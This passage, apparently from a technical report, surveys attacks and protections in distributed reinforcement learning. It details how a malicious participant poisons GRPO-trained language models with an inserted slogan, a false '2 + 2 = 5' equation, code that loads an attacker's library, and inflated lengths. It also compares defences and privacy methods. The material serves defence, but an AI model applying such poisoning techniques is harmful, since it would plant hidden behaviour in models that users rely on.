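| Weighting by test reward | None | 1 of 2 | A test environment and positive scores |
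| Trying out one another's policies | None | 1 of 4, 1 of 12 | Mostly honest score reports |

### Learning from other participants' responses

Participants training a language model together can exchange responses instead of gradients. Each participant scores the responses it receives and trains its own copy of the model on them. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this exchange when the participants train with GRPO.

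Suppose a response begins with an irrelevant slogan and then solves the problem. Because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, the slogan gets as much credit as the solution, and the model learns to write both. The reward is correct, so recalculating it wouldn't reveal anything wrong.

Blagoev and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters, with one of the four participants malicious. Each iteration used 32 mathematics or programming problems with 12 responses to each. They measured how often the honest participants' models copied the behaviour, averaged over five runs:

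| What the attacker sent | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions that began with "All hail to the thief" | Nearly 100% of responses had the phrase within about 40 iterations |
| Solutions containing 2 + 2 = 5 or 2 × 2 = 5 | About 90% success |
| Programs that loaded the attacker's code library | Over 50% success |
| The longest correct response out of 80 attempts | Responses more than doubled in length |

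The library could be harmless during training and become malicious once people were using the model. The success rate for the false equation understates the harm because it excludes cases where the models gave a different wrong answer to 2 + 2.

Attacks are easier when the attacker chooses the problems. To teach the false equation, the attacker had to pick problems in which 2 + 2 comes up naturally. A participant who picks a problem and supplies all 12 responses also controls the responses' advantages, and so needs a smaller share of the system. When everyone answers the same problems, correct responses from honest participants reduce the advantage of the attacker's responses, so the attack gets harder as the models improve. With 3-billion-parameter models, most attacks took longer but still worked.

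Hiding the correct answers from participants didn't help, because the attacker could solve each problem several times and use the most common answer. A penalty for moving away from the original model offered little protection either. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference labels, because GRPO doesn't use any. But the paper assumes a trusted, centralised system, which excludes attacks by outside participants.

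### Two checks on the text

Blagoev and colleagues also propose a defence that takes less compute. It runs each response through the receiver's own model and checks that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point. This works only if all participants have the same weights. The check stopped the slogan and the code library but missed the false equation, because "5" was among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =".

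The other defence uses a separate language model to judge each response, and sets the reward to zero if the judge finds errors or irrelevant content. It also stopped the slogan and the library. The honest models learned the false equation for about 50 iterations, then unlearned it.

Neither defence stopped the attack that lengthened responses. Those responses were correct, and the model had really written them. The paper suggests a length limit for each kind of task, though this could also cut off legitimate solutions to hard problems.

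The judge's quality depended on its instructions. A 14-billion-parameter judge that explained its criticisms accepted only 3.75% of responses containing the slogan, but it also rejected about a quarter of good solutions. The same judge accepted 86% of responses containing the slogan when asked only for a verdict. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 37% even when it explained its criticisms, often because it didn't treat the slogan as a problem. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test an attacker who writes text meant to deceive the judge.

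### Proving which model ran

INTELLECT-2 accepts rollouts from strangers' computers, so it has to check that each worker ran the right model and not a smaller one. It does this with a method from *TOPLOC* (2025). *DiFR* (2025) explains that a TOPLOC worker records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and encodes them compactly as a polynomial. A validator then runs the worker's text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations, allowing for small differences between GPUs.

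This fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. If the layer has 4,096 two-byte activations per token, sending them all would take 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 262 kB. Validation is much faster than generating the response because the validator can process all the tokens at once. In INTELLECT-2, validators check rollouts before the trainer uses them, and a worker that submits an invalid one is removed.

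Grail, a system from the decentralised training project Templar, uses a similar method. Workers commit to short summaries of the model's hidden activations, and validators recompute them at positions chosen with public random numbers, so workers can't predict which positions the validators will check.

In its own tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, without false alarms. But *DiFR* reports that the method fails to detect small changes, such as rounding the weights to fewer bits. *TensorCommitments* (2026) criticises TOPLOC for checking only one layer, and describes small changes throughout the network that could alter an answer without being detected.

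A more basic limitation is that the fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. If a worker secretly tells the model to praise tacos, the validator can detect this, because it runs the text without that instruction and gets different activations. But a worker can also write a response by hand, run the right model over it and submit a genuine fingerprint, so the slogan attack would pass. *DiFR* describes the fingerprint as proof of "reconstructability", not of authentic generation.

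INTELLECT-2 also checks whether the tokens' probabilities look typical of the model's own output and whether the response ended at a plausible point. It assigns problems to workers, so an attacker can't choose problems that suit a false equation. The checks should catch clumsy insertions, but a single unlikely token is hard to distinguish from chance.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which a validator regenerates the response and compares every token. This works if every machine calculates in exactly the same way and the random seed is public. Someone other than the worker has to assign the seed, because a worker who could choose it might try 80 seeds and submit the longest correct response.

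Even an exact match doesn't show that the content is harmless. The honest models in the experiment soon produced the slogan themselves, and an exact replay would have confirmed those responses as genuine. In the table below, the results for the top-50 check and the judge come from Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, except in the last row. The other entries follow from how the checks work.

| Response | Fingerprint | Top-50 check | Judge | Exact replay with an assigned seed |
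|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted slogan | Passes | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| False equation | Passes | Passes | Learned at first, then unlearned | Stopped |
| Attacker's code library | Passes | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Longest of 80 correct responses | Passes | Passes | Passes | Stopped |
| Slogan the shared model has already learned | Passes | Passes | Probably stopped | Passes |

### An acceptance procedure

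Before opening the system to outsiders, the assessor runs it with simulated attackers. Attacks through updates should include AdAMInG, the Normalized attack and Zheng and Chen's attack, adapted to the training method. Attacks through responses should include all four of Blagoev and colleagues' attacks. The assessor starts with one attacker and adds more until the policy is clearly worse than in honest runs or copies the unwanted behaviour. This test is a better guide to what the system can tolerate than a theorem whose assumptions the system doesn't meet.

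The operator then decides who may join. A defence that works only while fewer than half of the participants are malicious fails if one person can register as half of them, so each account needs an identity check or a cost. A participant's influence shouldn't depend on self-reported figures, such as the number of transitions.

When an update arrives, a separate program checks its length and rejects it if any entry isn't a finite number, since one such entry can make the average unusable. The coordinator caps the update's overall size and applies the filter. It records which sites the filter rejects, because repeated rejections may come from an unusual building rather than an attacker. Before sending out the new weights, it tests them in a simulation of each building and keeps the old ones if performance drops sharply.

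The learner can check whether the trajectories participants send are physically possible. For example, a robot with a top speed of 2 metres a second can't get 5 metres closer to its destination in a tenth of a second. This check won't catch a carefully invented trip, so the operator should also repeat some trips with a trusted robot.

For language-model rollouts, the operator assigns the problems and seeds, checks the fingerprints, recalculates the rewards and limits the length. A judge then reads the text, or a random sample if it can't read everything. In Blagoev and colleagues' set-up, the attacker supplied 96 of the 384 responses in each iteration, so a 5% sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one of the attacker's responses. The trainer should wait for the judge's results before using the batch, because the models learned the slogan within a few dozen iterations.

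Blocking a participant that fails these checks doesn't remove what the policy has already learned from its contributions. The operator should go back to a checkpoint from before the first suspicious contribution and retrain without that participant's data.

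## Choosing protections and measuring their cost

A protection only works against an attacker in a particular position. If a hospital adds random noise while training a language model on confidential cases, the noise can stop someone who downloads the model from working out which cases it learned from. It doesn't hide the cases from the rollout worker, which has to read every one to generate the responses. Encryption can keep a coordinator from reading the warehouses' gradients, but customers still get a readable policy, which may reveal a floor plan.

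The assessor therefore goes back to the inventory and writes down, for each leak that the tests found, who could exploit it.

### What differential privacy limits

Encryption controls who can read a message, while differential privacy limits what a reader can learn from it. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

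Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under central differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Unlike in local differential privacy, the trainer works with the real data and protects only what it releases.

Under the formula, a membership-inference attack's true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the same calculation gives nearly 300%, so the guarantee by itself barely limits the attack at that false-positive rate.

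Real attacks are usually much less successful than the formula allows, because it covers the most exposed record possible and an attacker who knows all the others. An operator who accepts ε = 8 is partly relying on attacks being weaker than this worst case, and should also run a membership audit.

### Sampling, clipping, noise and accounting

The standard method, DP-SGD, has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Put each record into the batch independently, with a small probability q.
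2. **Clip.** Compute each record's gradient separately, and shrink it to length C if it is longer.
3. **Add noise.** Sum the clipped gradients, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divide by the expected batch size.
4. **Account.** Calculate the total ε for all rounds from q, σ and the number of rounds. In practice, operators usually choose ε first and then find the σ that achieves it.

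The gradient of the hand-worked Q-function was (−1.1, 0.55, −0.275) for the weights and −0.55 for the bias, with a length of 1.375. Clipping with C = 1 shrinks these to (−0.8, 0.4, −0.2) and −0.4. A reward of 101 instead of 1 would have produced the same four numbers after clipping, so both cases need the same amount of noise.

The noise hides the state. Clipping alone doesn't, because dividing the weight entries by the bias entry still gives (2, −1, 0.5). With σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, which is larger than any of the clipped gradient's four entries. The policy can still learn because the noise stays the same size however many gradients are in the sum. If the gradients from 1,000 records point in roughly the same direction, their sum is far larger than the noise.

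Random sampling reduces the amount of noise needed, since a record with a 2% chance of selection isn't used in most rounds. But standard privacy accounting doesn't apply to some designs, such as Ape-X, which draws high-priority transitions more often and sets the priorities based on the data.

### Deciding what counts as one record

The same ε can mean very different things depending on what the operator treats as one record.

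| Protected unit | What the guarantee covers | What it may leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | One moment of one trip | The trip, because neighbouring steps show nearly the same thing |
| Trajectory | One whole trip | A worker who appears on many trips, or a wall that appears on all of them |
| Prompt | One problem, with all the responses to it | A person who wrote many prompts |
| Person | Everything from or about one person | Facts about a building or group that many people's data reveal |
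| Site | Everything one warehouse contributes | Little about the site, but there may be too few sites to train a useful policy |

If a worker appears in k records, the ε for that worker is k times as large, and δ grows too. With ε = 1 per trip record, a worker who appears in 20 records has an ε of 20, which allows the probability of an output with that worker's records to differ from the probability without them by a factor of about 485 million.

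The privacy guarantee also depends on how often training uses each record. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (Rio, Barlier and Colin, 2025) treats one trajectory as one user, uses it for a single update and then discards it, so the guarantee for one update holds for the whole run. With a replay buffer, training may draw the same trajectory many times, and the privacy accounting has to include every use.

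### DP-GRPO

In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (October 2026), Zhao and colleagues describe DP-GRPO, which they believe provides the first differential privacy guarantee for RLVR. The protected unit is one prompt with its reference answer.

DP-GRPO combines the gradients from all of a prompt's responses and then clips the result once to length C, so one prompt can move the sum by at most C, however many responses it has. Generating more responses therefore doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. If a trainer instead clipped each response's gradient to C, a prompt with eight responses could move the sum by up to 8C, and the trainer would need eight times as much noise for the same guarantee.

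The method works because GRPO compares a response only with other responses to the same prompt. If a trainer normalised rewards across the whole batch, one prompt could change the gradients of all the others, and the limit would no longer hold.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by adjusting about 4.6 million added weights (LoRA). Each round used about 128 of nearly 7,000 prompts. Training lasted 50 rounds on MATH and 100 on the other two datasets, so on average it used each prompt less than twice. As a control, they ran the same procedure with every advantage set to zero, which kept the clipping and noise but removed the reward signal. All the results are for ε = 8:

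| Test | Original model | DP-GRPO | Gain over the no-reward control | Share of the non-private gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.1% | 51.6% | 2.65 points | 85% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7% | 74.3% | 3.24 points | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 66.7% | 71.5% | 4.26 points | 45% |

The model learned from the rewards, since it beat the control in every MATH and GSM8K run. On these two tests, it also beat private supervised fine-tuning by 2.3 to 3.8 points at the same ε. About half the MATH gain over the control came from putting answers in the required format, since the gain fell to 1.34 points when the scorer also accepted correct answers in other formats.

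The 85% and 90% figures offer limited reassurance because each compares DP-GRPO with a single non-private run that used different settings and gained only three to four points. On CommonsenseQA, non-private training gained 10.5 points, and private training gained 5.8 points less. The resulting 45% figure may be a better guide for a developer who expects a large improvement from reinforcement learning, though Zhao and colleagues tested only one small model.

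On the mathematics tests, the total noise vector was eight to nine times as long as the largest possible signal, but it was spread over 4.6 million directions. On MATH, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.0002 along any one direction, while the combined signal could reach 0.055. A single prompt could contribute at most 0.055/128, or about 0.0004, which is about twice that standard deviation, so at ε = 8 the noise hides an individual prompt only weakly.

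Lowering ε to 1 on MATH roughly doubled the noise and reduced the score by 0.57 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.19 to a gain of 0.06. A smaller ε is therefore worth trying before operators accept 8.

### What DP-GRPO leaves exposed

The proof rests on four assumptions, and real software meets some of them only approximately:

- The operator chooses the settings without looking at the private prompts. Zhao and colleagues chose theirs using pilot runs on the same prompts, and the stated ε doesn't include those runs.
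- One prompt doesn't affect another's gradient. On a busy machine, a slow check of one response could push another past the verifier's ten-second limit and change its reward.
- The random numbers stay secret. Files for resuming an interrupted run may contain the state of the random-number generator, and publishing them would void the guarantee.
- The computer does exact arithmetic, which real processors don't.

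The guarantee covers the added weights after every round, so an actor in a distributed system can't learn more than the limit allows by saving every broadcast and subtracting one from the next. However, releasing several models trained on the same prompts does increase the privacy loss.

The guarantee doesn't cover rollouts, rewards, individual prompts' gradients, response lengths or system logs. The rollout workers read the prompts, and the verifier reads the reference answers. If outside contributors generate the rollouts, as in INTELLECT-2, they receive the prompts directly. The guarantee also doesn't cover the original model's training data, so reinforcement learning could still make email addresses it memorised easier to extract.

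Asynchronous training may also break the sampling assumption. A trainer that fills each batch with whichever responses finish first is more likely to select prompts with short answers. Replacing prompts whose responses all get the same reward also makes selection depend on the data. A system that does either would need a new proof.

### The cost in control tasks

Rio and colleagues tested private policy gradients on simulated control tasks. The trainer sees every trajectory and adds the noise itself, so only the released policy is private. The numbers in brackets are noise multipliers, which play the same role as σ:

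| Task | Return without privacy | With less noise | With more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 493 | 496 (1.0) | 375 (3.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,105 | 1,549 (0.05) | 1,328 (0.1) |
| Hopper | 2,208 | 645 (0.05) | 809 (0.1) |
| Insulin dosing, first version | 79 | 110 (0.1) | 17 (0.5) |
| Insulin dosing, second version | 100 | 21 (0.1) | −25 (0.5) |

In Cart-Pole, adding noise for privacy barely reduced the return until the noise became large. In Hopper, even very little noise cut the return by more than 60%. In the dosing tasks, noise multipliers of 0.1 and 0.5 correspond to an ε of about 38 and 8. At ε ≈ 8, both versions lost most of their return, although Rio and colleagues describe the effect as "limited". The results varied a lot between runs, which may explain why the first version did better with a little noise than with none.

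### Vehicles that send one bit per weight

*Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (Salehi, Aras and colleagues, 2026) tested local differential privacy on 50 simulated vehicles learning to choose fast routes with a Q-network of 29,653 weights.

Each vehicle limits its change to any weight to 0.02 in either direction, then sends one random bit per weight. At ε = 1, the probability of sending "up" ranges from 27% for the largest decrease to 73% for the largest increase. The server learns little from one vehicle's bits, but the average over many vehicles is correct apart from random error.

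A correlated version reduces that error by pairing the vehicles. Each pair shares a secret random number V between 0 and 1. One vehicle uses V to choose its bit, and the other uses 1 − V. If neither has changed a weight, one sends "up" and the other "down", and their errors cancel exactly.

With perfect communication, the average trip took 111.8 seconds without privacy. With privacy, the averages in seconds were:

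| Method | ε = 0.3 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated bits | 165.3 | 144.7 | 125.7 |
| Independent bits | 206.6 | 187.7 | 138.3 |
| Laplace noise on each weight | 257.1 | 196.9 | 121.5 |
| Normally distributed noise on each weight | 412.8 | 226.2 | 164.6 |

These are averages of five runs that differed widely. Correlated bits had a statistically clear advantage over independent bits only at ε = 1.

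The team also attacked the updates to infer which of ten roads a vehicle had started on. After 100 rounds, the stronger attack was right 91% of the time without privacy protection. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy fell to 30% with correlated bits and 22% with independent ones, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The guarantee, however, covers only one weight in one round. Adding up ε = 1 over the 29,653 weights in a single upload gives ε = 29,653, and tighter accounting would still leave it in the thousands. Salehi and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing ε = 1 for a whole upload would produce a typical error of about 4.4 in each weight, even after averaging over 50 vehicles. That is more than 200 times the largest change a vehicle may make. They didn't test routing with that much noise, so the travel times they report come with only a weak guarantee, and the evidence for privacy comes mainly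 from the attacks they tried.

Correlated bits also depend on every vehicle keeping secret the key that generates the shared random numbers. One dishonest vehicle could give the key to the server and remove the guarantee for all of them. In a safer variant, each vehicle uses the shared number only some of the time. When it does so 75% of the time, an ε of 1 rises to 2.63 if the server learns the shared numbers.

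Sending single bits reduced a signed upload from 114 to 8.7 kilobytes. With realistic radio links, the server received 26.5 updates per round on average instead of 19.6, so this protection also improved communication.

### Homomorphic encryption

If the three sites encrypt the values 12, 30 and 7 homomorphically, the coordinator can combine the encrypted messages into one that decrypts to their sum, 49, without seeing the individual values.

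The protection depends on who holds the decryption key. If the coordinator has it, the coordinator can read every update. If all three sites have the same key, the coordinator can read every update with the help of any one site. It is safer to split the key so that all the sites must take part in decryption. The coordinator then can't see even the total, which it would see under secure aggregation. The sites do see the total, and each can subtract its own update to get the sum of the other two.

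*FedBit*, SHE-LoRA and similar systems try to reduce the overhead of encryption, which varies greatly with network size and hardware. *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026) reports figures for CKKS, a common scheme for approximate arithmetic on encrypted data. For a network of 71,700 weights, close to the warehouses' 69,635, encryption took 58 milliseconds and decryption took 14. The larger messages raised communication time from 6 to 117 milliseconds. Security, including digital signatures, added 208 milliseconds per round, or 6.4% of the 3,264 milliseconds spent on training.

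Encryption can add far more overhead for larger networks. In *FedBit* (2025), it took 51.9% of each round for an image classifier on an ordinary processor, and 4.5% with hardware acceleration. In *SHE-LoRA* (2025), encrypting only selected LoRA weights of a language model reduced communication by 99.7% compared with encrypting them all. The other weights remain readable, and the TRACE attack needed only a tenth of a gradient's entries, so an operator should test attacks on the unencrypted part before relying on selective encryption.

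Unlike differential privacy, encryption adds no deliberate noise. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) reports that encryption largely preserves accuracy, apart from small numerical errors in schemes such as CKKS.

In 2020, the cryptographers Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that those small errors may allow someone who sees both a CKKS-encrypted message and its decrypted result to recover the secret key. A coordinator could see both, because it handles the encrypted sum and may later receive the decrypted weights. The usual remedy is to add noise to decrypted results before sharing them, so the assessor should check that the software does this.

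Encryption also prevents the coordinator from filtering out suspicious updates, and the coordinator can return a false total unless the sites can check it.

### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is part of a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted and separate from the rest of the machine. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program, a process called *attestation*. The warehouses could check this statement before sending their gradients to a coordinator's machine.

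A program inside trusted hardware works on readable data and can take a median, reject a suspicious gradient or add privacy noise that the coordinator can't leave out. Trusted hardware can also hide prompts from the owner of a rollout machine. Homomorphic encryption could do this in principle, but running a large language model on encrypted text is far too slow for normal training.

Researchers at Phala Network found in 2024 that most language-model queries slowed by less than 7% on a single Nvidia H100 processor. Jonghyun Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that a training step across four processors took eight times as long on average, because the processors had to encrypt and check every message between them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors encrypt these links in hardware, which should reduce the slowdown.

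The main weakness of trusted hardware is that the machine's owner may be able to break it. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems. These included attestation keys, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine look protected. The attack requires physical access, which a cloud company has. Trusted hardware also can't hide what the program sends out, so the new weights still leak any information they contain.

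### Matching protections to attackers

Supeksala and colleagues judge defences by whether they obscure, limit or encrypt the component under attack. The assessor also needs to know which attacker each defence stops. In the table, "limits" means that differential privacy bounds what the attacker can learn about the chosen unit.

| Protection | Outside eavesdropper | Coordinator or its host | Other participants | User of the finished policy | Example of the cost |
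|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Hides contents, but not size or timing | None | None | None | Usually small |
| Secure aggregation | Hides single updates | Shows only the sum, if the sites check that they have the same weights | They can subtract their own share from the sum | None | About 13% more data for the warehouses |
| Homomorphic encryption, split key | Hides updates | Hides updates and the sum | They can subtract their own share from the sum | None | 6.4% of training time, including signatures |
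| Trusted hardware for the coordinator | Hides updates, if the link into it is encrypted | Hides updates, unless the host breaks the hardware | They can subtract their own share from the sum | None | Under 7% on one GPU, eight times slower on four |
| Noise added by each participant | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Trips 29% to 102% longer at ε = 1 per weight |
| Noise added by a trusted trainer | Only for released weights | None, because the trainer sees the data | Limits, if they see only the weights | Limits | 5.8 points on CommonsenseQA at ε = 8 |

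None of these protections corrects false data, so the operator still needs the checks on updates and trajectories, and some protections make those checks harder.

### A choice for the three warehouses

Suppose a cloud company runs the coordinator. The warehouses want to hide individual trips from the company and from one another. They also want to prevent customers from recovering a floor plan.

The sites start with TLS and signatures. An ML-DSA-44 signature, the main type that Salehi and colleagues tested, takes up 2,420 bytes, or less than 2% of a masked gradient. To protect the gradients, the sites can use masks or homomorphic encryption. Encryption would also hide the sum of the gradients, but the coordinator needs readable weights to test each new policy in simulation, so masks are enough. The sites exchange keys directly, compare fingerprints of the weights, and stop the round if a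 site drops out.

Masks make it impossible to take a median of the three updates, but this matters little when the buildings differ. The simulation test and the ability to return to an earlier checkpoint matter more.

Masks don't stop warehouse A from subtracting its own gradient from the total and attacking the sum of the other two. Noise could limit this attack, but only if the unit it protects is a suitable one. If the sites want ε = 8 for a whole site over 1,000 rounds, with δ = 0.00001, the noise multiplier σ has to be about 19. Random sampling can't reduce it, because all three sites take part in every round. Even along the direction of the summed gradient, the noise would have a standard deviation of 19C, where C is the clipping limit for each site. The sum itself can't exceed 3C, so the policy would learn almost nothing.

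Protecting one trip is much more practical. If each site has 10,000 trips and each trip has a 1% chance of selection, a round uses about 300 trips across the three sites. With σ = 1 and the same δ and number of rounds, ε is about 2. The signal can reach 300C, while the noise along any one direction is 1C. Each site adds the full amount of noise in case the other two cooperate and subtract their own, which makes the total noise about 1.7 times as large. Each site also has to compute and clip a separate gradient for every trip.

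Trip-level noise protects a single trip, but for a worker who appears on 20 trips ε is about 40, which is too high to protect the worker usefully. The noise doesn't usefully protect the floor plan either, because the same walls affect thousands of trips. The warehouses should therefore add it only if individual trips are sensitive and the tests show that the combined gradient or the finished policy reveals them.

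The assessor measures the effect of the noise by training policies with and without it, using the same set of random seeds. The comparison should include completed trips, travel time, collisions, training time and data sent. The assessor also repeats the attacks with an attacker who knows about the noise.

To hide warehouse C's floor plan, the warehouses can add simulated buildings to the training and repeat the floor-plan search on the new policy. If the search still recovers the layout, C's owner has to either accept that customers may learn it or keep C's data out of the training.
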